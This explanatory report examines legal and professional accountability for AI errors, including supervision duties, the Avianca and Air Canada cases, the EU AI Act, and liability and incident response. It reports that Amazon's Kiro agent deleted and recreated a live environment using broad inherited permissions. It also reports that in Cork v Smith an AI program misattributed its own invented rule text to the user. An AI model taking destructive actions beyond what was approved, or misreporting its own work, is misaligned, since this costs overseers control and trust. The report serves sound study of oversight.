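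Buying an established product doesn't remove the duty to check its output. The law firm CMS's *Artificial intelligence in litigation practice post Ayinde and Mazur* describes an October 2025 case in which the County Court at Birmingham ordered lawyers to pay wasted costs over fictitious authorities in an AI-generated witness statement. The AI feature was part of a widely used case management platform. The judge blamed the firm for failing to verify the output and supervise the work, rather than the feature itself.

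### The SRA's June 2026 guidance on supervision

The SRA's *Effective supervision* explains how solicitors should oversee work they delegate. The regulator updated it in June 2026, after the Court of Appeal ruled that staff who are not authorised lawyers may carry out litigation tasks for an authorised lawyer, who remains responsible for those tasks.

The guidance's short section on AI requires firms to ensure that people review AI output with appropriate scrutiny and professional judgement. An authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility for any legal service that AI helps to deliver. The guidance doesn't set a required number of checks or list approved tools.

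Its advice on supervising people is more detailed, and much of it also suits a team that uses a model. The amount of checking should depend on the possible harm to the client, how much judgement the work requires, the worker's track record and the supervisor's other commitments. For high-risk work, the supervisor may need some awareness of every file. For routine, low-risk work, a small sample may be enough, but it should include work that nobody has asked the supervisor to look at. If the client team's partner examines only the contract dates the analyst has marked as doubtful, the partner won't find the errors the analyst missed.

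In one example from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, a solicitor with three years' experience supervises a colleague who has 20 years' experience but isn't authorised as a lawyer. The solicitor still can't pass responsibility to that colleague. The same reasoning applies to a model that extracts dates better than any analyst. Its accuracy may justify checking less of its work, but a lawyer remains accountable for the result.

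Another fictional example closely resembles a silent error. A firm's paralegals advise clients on leases by filling in a template, and the property developer then changes its standard lease. The paralegals don't know that they need to read each lease, and the partner in charge neither samples their work nor looks into the first complaints. The problem lasts more than five years, and the firm is fined £15,000. In a further example, a supervisor discusses cases with a team of 12 only when they ask questions, and the firm is fined £30,000.

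A firm can face action for a serious failure of supervision even if no client suffers direct harm. The SRA also expects firms to be able to show what supervision they chose and why. The client team's assignment table, with a recorded reason for each delegation level, would provide much of that evidence. The team would also need its checking records to show that the analyst had opened the contracts.

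### The August 2026 warning notice

The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from August, applies existing rules to AI. It states that AI "has no separate legal personality" and that solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. A solicitor who fails to have proper regard to the notice risks disciplinary action.

Several people can be in breach over the same false citation. The solicitor who submits it may have misled the court, and a supervisor may have failed to review the work adequately. The firm needs effective systems for managing the risk, and its compliance officer must take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm follows the rules. Holding one party accountable doesn't excuse the others, and Kiener makes a similar argument about moral responsibility.

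The Upper Tribunal (2026) likewise held, in two immigration cases, that a solicitor who delegates work to another fee-earner remains responsible for supervising it and ensuring its accuracy. Large firms have had problems with AI-generated references, and one, Pinsent Masons, reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, according to the legal publisher Chambers.

The notice also covers breaches of confidentiality, which reviewing a model's output can't prevent. A solicitor who pastes a client's letters into a public chatbot breaches confidentiality before the model writes anything. The client may also permanently lose legal professional privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer out of court. The SRA warns that paid tools can carry this risk too. It expects firms to satisfy themselves that client data stays in a secure environment, that unauthorised people can't see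 it, and that the provider doesn't keep it longer than necessary or train models on it without explicit permission.

For the client team, this means checking a drafting tool's terms and settings before uploading the first supply contract. The technology lead is responsible for that step under the assignment table, but a solicitor in the same position would still have their own duty after the lead's approval.

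### Lawyers' duties in the United States

The American Bar Association, the main national association of US lawyers, has issued a formal opinion on generative AI that emphasises accuracy, confidentiality and supervision, according to *Responsible Legal Augmentation* (Abbasi, 2025). The association also considers understanding how the technology is changing to be part of a lawyer's duty of competence. Its opinions are advisory, and the states and courts set and enforce the binding rules.

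The best-known US case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a lawyer submitted material from ChatGPT to a federal court in New York. Neither the opposing lawyer nor the court could find seven of the cited cases. When the court ordered the lawyer to produce them, he went back to ChatGPT for summaries instead of looking for the originals. The judge described the legal analysis in one of the summaries as "gibberish" and imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm.

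Consequences in later cases have varied widely. The High Court collected examples in an appendix to its judgment. A federal appeals court referred one lawyer for possible discipline, a Missouri court dismissed an appeal over multiple fake citations, and a Texas court chose not to report a lawyer. In May 2025, in a case against the insurer State Farm, a federal judge in California criticised the plaintiff's lawyers, who had removed two invented citations but left others in.

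The problem also affects expert witnesses. In January 2025, in a case about deepfakes, a federal judge in Minnesota criticised an expert witness on AI and misinformation who had used AI to draft a report and cited academic articles that did not exist. A consultant who gives evidence in court could make the same mistake.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Lawyers have special duties to courts, but an ordinary business can also be liable for what its AI system tells a customer. An example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page that correctly said the airline did not grant the fare after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused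 him a partial refund.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

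Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The table shows how they would apply to the wrong contract date if the same test governed the client's claim.

| Element | Air Canada | The client report |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care | The airline was serving a customer | The firm was advising a client |
| An untrue or misleading statement | Moffatt could claim the fare after travelling | The contract ends in 2031 |
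| Carelessness | The airline did not take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate | Depends on how the analyst and partner checked the date |
| Reasonable reliance | A customer need not check one part of a website against another | Depends on what the firm told the client about its checks |
| Loss as a result | The difference in fares | The client paid too much for the manufacturer |

Air Canada lost on all five elements, and the tribunal ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The third matters most to the client team. The tribunal held only that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, not that a business must pay for every wrong answer. A firm that tested its model, checked the date against the signed contract and looked for amendments would have a much better defence than one that trusted the draft.

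The decision is a weak precedent. It doesn't bind other courts, the sum was small, and Air Canada supplied little evidence. The airline relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the decision doesn't settle whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it.

Under English law, most contracts for services include an implied promise to use reasonable care and skill, so a consultancy's client could also sue for breach of contract. The client would sue the firm, which could then decide internally how to deal with the analyst and partner.

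### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Unlike these cases, the European Union's AI Act sets duties in advance. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or have others develop them, from deployers, which use a system under their own authority in the course of their work. A consultancy that subscribes to a drafting tool is a deployer.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use, including by understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. The article names automation bias as a tendency that overseers should remain aware of.

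The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of those systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer with ten minutes to check 50 claims would arguably lack that support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams treat an organisation chart as sufficient proof of oversight.

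These duties cover only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists many of them, including uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Classification depends on the system's purpose and how an organisation uses it, so the same model can be high-risk in one use and not in another. IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers general questions from staff with a system that ranks job applicants. The client team's report on a parts manufacturer would probably fall outside the list, even though a mistake in it could cost £200,000.

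The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The industry association Leaseurope gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants
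- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products

In December 2026, a deployer therefore does not yet have to meet the Article 26 duties. A firm buying a recruitment tool on a three-year contract should still plan for them, because they will apply before the contract ends.

### Claims against developers

Liability has moved only slightly towards developers. The law firm RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) describes a US case that could change this, *Nippon Life Insurance v. OpenAI*. A woman had settled a dispute over disability benefits and agreed not to bring further claims. ChatGPT told her that her former lawyers were "gaslighting" her when they said the case was closed, and helped her draft about 40 court filings to reopen it.

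Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, alleging that it practised law without a licence, induced the woman to break the settlement, and assisted an abuse of the court process. OpenAI denies liability, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, and has asked the court to dismiss the case. The case differs from the client team's situation because no professional stood between the model and the court. Even if Nippon Life wins, a developer could argue that a consultancy's analyst and partner should have caught the contract date.

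The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 explicitly treats software as a product. As adopted, it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. It compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a company that overpaid to buy a manufacturer because of a wrong date could not use it.

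The SAFE AI Act, a US proposal, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the act is still a discussion draft, so nobody can sue under it.

### How contracts and insurance divide the loss

For now, what a firm can recover from its vendor depends mostly on their contract. A vendor may promise that the service will be available and secure without promising that its output will be correct. Its terms can also restrict how customers use the output. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by RPC, ban using ChatGPT for tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A firm that lets an agent send unreviewed legal advice would breach that term, which would weaken any claim against OpenAI.

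Software contracts also commonly limit the vendor's liability, often to the fees from a set period. English courts can sometimes refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a vendor's standard terms, but a firm shouldn't depend on that. It is better to ask before signing whether the vendor will accept a higher limit for breaking specific promises, such as giving notice before it changes the model.

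The firm's professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims that its work was negligent, is likely to matter more. Suppose the wrong contract date costs the client £200,000 and the firm is liable for all of it. The vendor had promised that its tool would check every date against the latest amendment, but limited its liability to a year's fees of £6,000. The firm's policy has an excess of £10,000, the part of a claim that the firm pays itself. If the insurer keeps whatever the vendor pays, the loss divides as follows:

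| Who pays | The policy covers the error | The policy excludes AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Insurer | £184,000 | £0 |
| Firm | £10,000 | £194,000 |

The vendor pays 3% of the loss in both cases, even though it broke its promise. The insurance policy's wording makes a £184,000 difference to the firm. The partner should therefore ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers work a model has drafted, and whether a person must review that work for the cover to apply. The firm also needs to describe its use of AI accurately when it applies for insurance, because an insurer may refuse or reduce a payment if the firm misrepresented its working practices.

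Insurance can compensate a client, but the professional is still accountable to a regulator. For example, the Solicitors Regulation Authority can still investigate a solicitor whose insurer has paid the whole claim.

### Do duties on users leave developers too little incentive?

If vendors pay so little for errors, they may have too little reason to prevent them. Suppose a tool often overlooks amendments, so 5,000 firms each spend £2,000 a year checking contract dates. The vendor could fix the problem for £3 million and save its customers £10 million a year, but it pays for none of the checking and little of the damage from errors the checks miss. It will fix the tool only if it expects to earn back the £3 million through higher prices or more customers.

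Competition should provide some of that incentive, since each firm would gain by paying up to £2,000 more a year for a better tool. But buyers must be able to recognise the better tool, which silent errors make difficult. A small firm may not be able to afford a test large enough to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 2%. Kalai and colleagues found that the public benchmarks buyers might use instead have often rewarded guessing.

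There are still good reasons to keep the main duty on users. Only the firm has the client's files and knows what depends on them. If the vendor paid for every error, the firm would have less reason to check. Holding the firm responsible for its advice also gives the client a simple remedy, because the client doesn't have to prove how a model it never used went wrong.

Broad liability could also lead developers to withdraw useful services. RPC suggests that a successful claim like Nippon Life's would encourage developers to block public chatbots from giving tailored legal advice. Insurers would broadly welcome this, because they now pay to defend law firms against long, often unfounded claims written with chatbots' help. But some people who can't afford a lawyer would lose a source of help, and RPC acknowledges this concern about access to justice.

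In the contract example, the vendor's share is so low because of the £6,000 limit, not because the firm has a duty to check. A solicitor can be fully accountable to the SRA and still sue a vendor that broke its promise. Lawmakers or large customers could therefore leave the duty to check with the firm and raise the limit for faults that the vendor is better placed to find. An unannounced update that stops a tool from reading amendments is a good example, because the vendor can test the update on thousands of contracts before releasing it, while each firm may discover the fault only after a wrong date has reached a client.

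## Responding when an error gets out

After a wrong date has reached a client, a team can still limit the harm. Suppose the client's lawyers call two weeks after the report's release to say that the supply contract ends in 2028, not 2031. The client plans to make its offer on Friday. The team should respond in this order:

1. Stop anyone from relying on the wrong date, and stop using the model for the same task.
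2. Find other work that may contain the same error.
3. Correct the report and tell everyone the error may have harmed.
4. Preserve the record of how the team produced the report.
5. Reconstruct where the error entered and which checks missed it.
6. Change the process.
7. Settle who is individually accountable.

Warning the client comes first because the client's decision can't wait for an investigation. The team can assemble the record afterward, but nobody should delete or overwrite anything in the meantime. Individual accountability comes last because nobody can judge an analyst fairly without knowing how much time the analyst had and which documents were in the folder.

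### Warning the client and searching other reports

The partner phones the client the same day and asks it not to use any of the contract dates in the report until the team has confirmed them. The technology lead suspends the agent's permission to send reports but leaves its sessions and files intact. The team can keep using the model for unrelated tasks such as formatting tables.

Where to search depends on the likely cause. If the model took the date from an unsigned extension to 2031 in the folder, other reports whose folders contain unsigned documents are also at risk. If the team has used the tool for three months, it has issued 120 reports. Each has five contract dates, so checking all 600 would take 60 hours at six minutes per date. The analyst should start with clients who have not yet acted on their reports.

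Checking a random sample of 60 dates would take only six hours and could reveal a widespread problem. But if the analyst found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%, or 30 wrong dates, so the sample can't show that the unchecked reports are correct.

The correction should give the wrong date, the right one and the effect on the advice. In this case the valuation also changes, because it counted three years of income that the contract doesn't guarantee. The team should mark the correction clearly instead of quietly replacing the file, and send it to everyone who received the report, including the client's bank.

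A correction without an explanation may not be enough. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon lawsuit over a family winery in which the plaintiff's lawyers filed 15 invented case citations and eight fabricated quotations in three briefs over five months. When the errors were discovered, the lawyers gave no explanation and offered only to file a list of corrections if the other side asked the court for sanctions.

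### The second letter in Cork v Smith

A false explanation can do more damage than the original error, as the law firm Pinsent Masons found in 2026. In the High Court judgment *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Mullen (2026) traced the episode through the firm's messages and AI transcripts.

The firm had asked the court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to other practitioners because he was changing firms. Its draft order would also have released him from liability for his past work. On 20 March, the court asked what power it had to release a liquidator. A junior associate asked an AI program that the firm was piloting, which generated the text of a rule granting that power. The real rule 12.37(5) deals with who may apply for a transfer. The firm presented the invented text as the rule in a letter dated 30 March.

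The judge looked up the rule, could not find the quoted words, and asked the firm to explain. An AI program had invented the text and nobody had checked it. Rather than simply say so, the associate used the same program to draft the reply. After the associate pasted in the real rule, the program's output stated that the quoted wording did not exist and recommended admitting this frankly. The associate told it to remove an apology from the draft and add a reason for citing the rule.

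The associate then told a senior associate that the text had been a summary. The senior associate, who did not know about the AI, replied that the letter should explain which provisions the summary came from, using "X Y and Z" as a placeholder. The associate pasted this message into the program, which replaced the placeholder with provisions. The resulting letter contained an apology and a false explanation.

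Mullen found the explanation "impossible to accept", ordered witness statements and held a hearing. The firm handed over 59 pages of AI transcripts, agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs and reported itself to the solicitors' regulator. Mullen accepted that the senior associate and the partner had not meant to mislead the court, and left it to the regulator to investigate what the junior associate had believed.

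According to Mullen, a true explanation and a proper apology might have ended the matter, apart from the clients' costs for the first letter. The firm could have replied truthfully before fully investigating, by withdrawing the quotation, saying it didn't yet know where the text came from, and promising an explanation by a certain date. The client team can do the same if it doesn't yet know why the report says 2031.

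Someone other than the person who made the error should also approve the explanation. Nobody at Pinsent Masons showed the second letter to the partner, although he had approved the first.

### What the record must hold

The transcripts and messages let Mullen trace the invented rule from the first question to the final letter. A team's record needs seven kinds of information for someone to trace an error this way.

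| What to keep | For the contract date | In Cork v Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The version that wrote the draft, with its tools and file access | A program the firm was piloting |
| Instructions | The full request and any later messages | The associate twice asked for the exact text of the rule |
| Sources | The signed contract, the unsigned extension and the date each entered the folder | The program could not retrieve the rule |
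| Outputs | Every draft, including any warnings | Repeated warnings to check the official text |
| Edits | Who changed what, and when | The associate removed the quotation marks after both supervisors had approved the draft |
| Checks | Who compared which claim with which document | Apparently nobody compared the text with the rule |
| Approval | Who released which version | The partner approved it at 1.10pm and the senior associate at 2.10pm; it went out at 2.51pm |

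Teams can easily confuse the last two rows. The partner approved the documents in a message saying they looked "good to go", but he had taken the quotation at face value. The senior associate gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already looked at it. The letter therefore had two approvals, but nobody had checked its central claim. If the form had required an entry such as "rule 12.37(5), compared with the official website", someone would have had to open the rule or knowingly make a false entry.

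A model's account of its own error can't replace the record. On 30 March, the associate asked the program where the quotation had come from, and it answered that the associate had supplied the text. The associate had asked the program to refer to the rule, but the program had generated the wording ten days earlier.

The team should save its own copy of these records where the model can't edit it, since a provider may delete old conversations and an agent with write access could change the records. The team should keep them for as long as a client can sue, which in England is usually six years for breach of contract. Because the records contain clients' information, the team also has to limit who can read them.

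To find where the error entered, the analyst works backwards from the released report to the earliest draft that gives 2031, then looks at which files the model had opened. The analyst then asks why each later check failed. Perhaps nobody did it, or it compared the date with the same unsigned extension, or it produced a warning that nobody acted on.

Rerunning the original request also helps, if the same model version is still available. If 2031 appears in seven of ten runs, the unsigned extension regularly causes the error. If it appears in none, the error may be rarer, although ten runs without it are consistent with an error rate as high as 26%.

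### Amazon's Cost Explorer interruption

People can describe the same incident very differently depending on which part of the chain of events they emphasise. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption in one region in mainland China. It affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending.

The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, engineers allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make certain changes. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such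 changes would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. It also said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting, unless a user configures it otherwise.

Both accounts fit a single chain of events:

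1. An engineer's role had more permissions than it should have had.
2. Kiro worked with those permissions.
3. Nobody else had to approve the change.
4. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment.
5. Cost Explorer stopped working for customers in the region.

Amazon emphasises the permissions, while the Financial Times emphasises the deletion of the environment. On this reading, the incident required both. With narrower permissions, Kiro could not have deleted the environment, and if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, the excess permissions might have gone unnoticed. In its public statement, Amazon rejects the newspaper's conclusion about the cause but does not describe what Kiro did.

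Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. The permissions would have allowed that, but an engineer might have been less likely to delete a working environment. To find out, Amazon would need to compare how often agents and engineers make destructive mistakes on similar tasks with the same permissions. It said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but published no error rates with that claim.

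The following table applies the seven steps to the incident.

| Step | What it would involve | What Amazon has said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further use | Suspend Kiro's access to live systems | No details of the first hours |
| Find other affected work | Look for other roles with excess permissions | No second event affected AWS |
| Correct and tell | Restore the service and inform customers in the region | One service in one region was affected |
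| Preserve the record | Save Kiro's session, the permissions and any approvals | It reviews incidents in a process called Correction of Error |
| Reconstruct | Find who set the permissions and why nobody had to approve the change | A misconfigured role caused the event |
| Change the process | Narrow the permissions and require approval for deletions | It now requires peer review for access to live systems |
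| Settle accountability | Question the engineer and the owners of the permissions and approval rules | "User error" |

The Decoder argues that these safeguards fit poorly with Amazon's explanation because the company introduced them only after the incident. But a company can sensibly add safeguards against user error. Peer review could have helped whichever explanation is right, since a second engineer might have questioned the permissions or the deletion.

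Blaming "user error" is more troubling if the inquiry stops there. The engineer can answer for letting Kiro proceed, but someone else may have set the role's permissions or decided that agents should inherit them. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never published its internal report, so outsiders can't tell how far the company investigated those decisions.

They also can't settle the dispute over a second incident. The Financial Times reported that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, was involved in one, and quoted a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

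### The disputed sign-off rule of March 2026

Outsiders have trouble judging a process change when the company and the press disagree about what changed. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact.

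*Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denies requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get such approval. Amazon also wrote that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reported documents suggest that Amazon did tighten some checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of a meeting document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. A senior vice president wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes this as a temporary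 measure for about 335 critical systems. These reports don't prove that the sign-off rule existed, because a company can slow down all changes to critical systems without adopting a special rule for AI.

The reported rule might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon links to AI. If the engineer acted on bad advice without using AI-written code, a reviewer looking only at the change might never have learned about the wiki. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, and that the mistake had a broader impact than its systems should have allowed. Another remedy could therefore be to limit how much of the site one change can affect.

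After the error about 2031, the client team could make a similar mistake by requiring the partner to reread every AI draft. The partner could miss such an error again, because the date would look plausible and the citation would point to a real document. Removing unsigned extensions from the model's folder, or labelling them clearly, would deal with the cause.

### Where four document checks failed

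Failures in written work can look alike to readers, who usually see a citation to a source that doesn't exist, but the check that should have caught the error differs from case to case.

In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the Australian government on an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic, found that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and repaid part of its fee. In the corrected version, it disclosed its use of GPT-4o but did not attribute the errors to the model. The recommendations stayed the same, so the government had to decide whether it could still trust them without the sources that had appeared to support them.

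In August 2026, lawyers defending the insurer State Farm admitted filing invented citations in a Los Angeles lawsuit over a fire-damaged home. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that one of them had used an AI tool called Irys, which she mistakenly believed was connected to her firm's legal database and checked citations internally. Seven nonexistent cases appeared across eight filings. The lead lawyer did not know she had used AI but accepted full responsibility for the filings.

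That lawyer relied on a check that did not exist. A firm can guard against this in a few minutes by giving a new tool ten invented citations before anyone depends on it. If the tool flags all ten, it probably detects at least 74% of invented citations. If it flags none, the firm still needs someone to look up every case.

The Accenture case is less settled. In November 2026, the AI detection company GPTZero alleged that 31 citations in three papers linked to the consultancy were fake. Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) reports that Accenture attributed the errors in one paper, on agriculture, to human error and said it had found no evidence that AI caused them. Accenture said the other two papers were not its official publications.

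GPTZero sells AI detection, so it has a commercial interest in finding such cases. Anyone can check whether a cited work exists, but a missing work doesn't prove that a model invented the reference, because people also garble references. Accenture could support its explanation by publishing the drafts and the history of each reference. Someone released the agriculture paper without finding the errors, whatever caused them.

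| Case | What nobody checked adequately | Who found the errors | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | References and a quotation | An academic | Corrected report and partial refund |
| Pinsent Masons | The text of a rule | The judge | A misleading letter, then full disclosure |
| State Farm's lawyers | Citations, which one lawyer thought the tool had checked | The homeowner's lawyers | An apology and a revised AI policy |
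| Accenture (alleged) | Citations | GPTZero | Blamed human error in one paper |

Outsiders found the errors in all four cases. Errors that a firm catches before release seldom make the news, so these cases don't show that internal checks rarely work.

A quick lookup would probably have caught most of these errors. According to *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026), GPTZero also examined a report on AI agents by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which then withdrew it. KPMG's report had 45 citations. At two minutes each, checking that every source existed would have taken an hour and a half, and checking that each one supported the claim would have taken longer.

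### Blame-free reviews and sanctions

Once the team knows what happened, it has to decide how to treat the people involved. In a blame-free review, staff explain what they did without being punished for honest mistakes, so the team hears about errors it would otherwise miss. Sanctions, such as a warning or a fine, give reviewers a personal reason to check the model's work. Each approach can undermine the other, since fear of punishment discourages reports and a guarantee of no punishment may encourage carelessness.

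In a well-known 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that units with better-rated leadership and teamwork had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson thought nurses in those units were more willing to discuss mistakes, not that they made more. The study was small and compared existing units, so it can't show that removing blame would raise reporting elsewhere. Still, it gives managers a reason not to treat a rise in reported errors as proof that the work has become worse.

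In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to report a mistake before anyone else discovers it. The protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations.

The evidence on how sanctions affect checking is less direct. The experiments on accountability and automation bias had mixed results, and they tested having to explain one's performance, which is milder than a fine or losing a licence.

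Court cases don't show whether penalties deter careless use of AI. A California lawyer received a record $10,000 fine in 2025 for a brief with 21 invented quotations, and the State Farm lawyers still filed nonexistent cases in the same state a year later. CalMatters cites a database with 1,922 legal cases involving hallucinations worldwide. But lawyers' use of AI has grown, which could raise the number of cases even if fines deter some lawyers, and nobody can count the lawyers who checked their citations because they had read about a fine.

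*Cork v Smith* supports both sides. The firm gave a full account only after the judge had ordered one and raised the possibility that someone had intended to mislead the court, so formal consequences helped bring out the truth. But fear of consequences might explain why the associate did not mention the AI earlier. This is a guess, because Mullen had no statement from the associate.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Without sanctions, eight errors a month escape from the client team. Suppose that sanctions make the analyst check more carefully, which reduces the number to 6.4. They also make staff less willing to report errors that they notice after release, so staff report 30% of these instead of 90%. If staff notice a share *s* of the escaped errors, and the team corrects every error they report, the numbers left uncorrected are:

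Without sanctions: 8 × (1 − 0.9*s*)

With sanctions: 6.4 × (1 − 0.3*s*)

The two are equal when *s* is about 0.30. If staff later notice half of the escaped errors, 4.4 remain uncorrected without sanctions and 5.4 with them. If staff notice only a tenth, the figures are 7.3 and 6.2. Protection for reporting is therefore more valuable where staff often discover their own errors, for example because they keep working with the same client. One report can also lead the team to the same error in other work, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

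The team can promise not to punish anyone for an honest mistake they report promptly, while making clear that this doesn't cover false records or attempts to hide an error. The promise should protect an analyst who writes "47 claims not checked", but not one who marks all 50 as checked without checking them all. If an analyst had the contract and time to read it but repeatedly didn't open it, the partner can require training or move the analyst to other work.

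This protection covers only discipline by the firm. The client can still claim compensation, and a professional regulator can still investigate. The partner should tell staff this before they rely on the protection.

A sanction can also require better procedures. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) describes a federal case in Maine in which a lawyer filed AI-generated citations without checking them. The judge ordered her to take a course on generative AI and to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a repeat. A firm that adopts such procedures should still test them with seeded errors, because people may not follow them.

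### Changing the delegation level and the tests

A single wrong contract date can get out even when the checks work as planned. With review by risk, the team expected about 0.4 decisive errors a month, or about five a year, to get past the analyst. Even if the partner catches none of them, the chance of two or more in the same month is only about 6%, assuming the errors occur independently. A second error in the same month would therefore be a reason to suspect that something had changed, such as the model or the type of contract.

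The team may still decide that five decisive errors a year are too many. It then needs a stricter process, even though everyone followed the existing one.

The team should lower the delegation level for the affected task while it investigates. Contract dates move from "draft for review" to "suggest", so the model lists every possible end date with its document and page, and the analyst decides which one applies. The model can keep drafting the rest of the report unless the search finds other kinds of error.

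The lasting change depends on where the error entered and which check missed it.

| What failed | Change in delegation or checking | New test |
|---|---|---|
| The model used an unsigned contract | The analyst chooses the date until the model passes the new test | Contracts with unsigned extensions and superseded amendments |
| The analyst compared the date with the wrong document | A second person confirms decisive dates | Seeded errors that cite a real but superseded document |
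| An assumed automatic check did not exist | A person looks up every source | Invented citations that the tool should flag |
| An agent could delete a live system | Deletion requires a second person's approval | A fault in a copy of the system that tempts the agent to delete it |
| Someone edited the report after approval | Any edit cancels the approval | A late change that the software should block |

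The wrong date should become a permanent test case, along with about 20 contracts that have related problems, such as superseded amendments. As with the original tests, the analyst should hold some of these back while the technology lead revises the instructions.

If the model then gets all 20 right, its error rate on such contracts could still be as high as about 14%. That result is enough to justify a trial at "draft for review", with the analyst tracing every contract date to a signed document. After 300 dates from different contracts without an error, the upper limit falls to 1%, and the partner can consider lighter checks for dates that wouldn't affect a client's decision.
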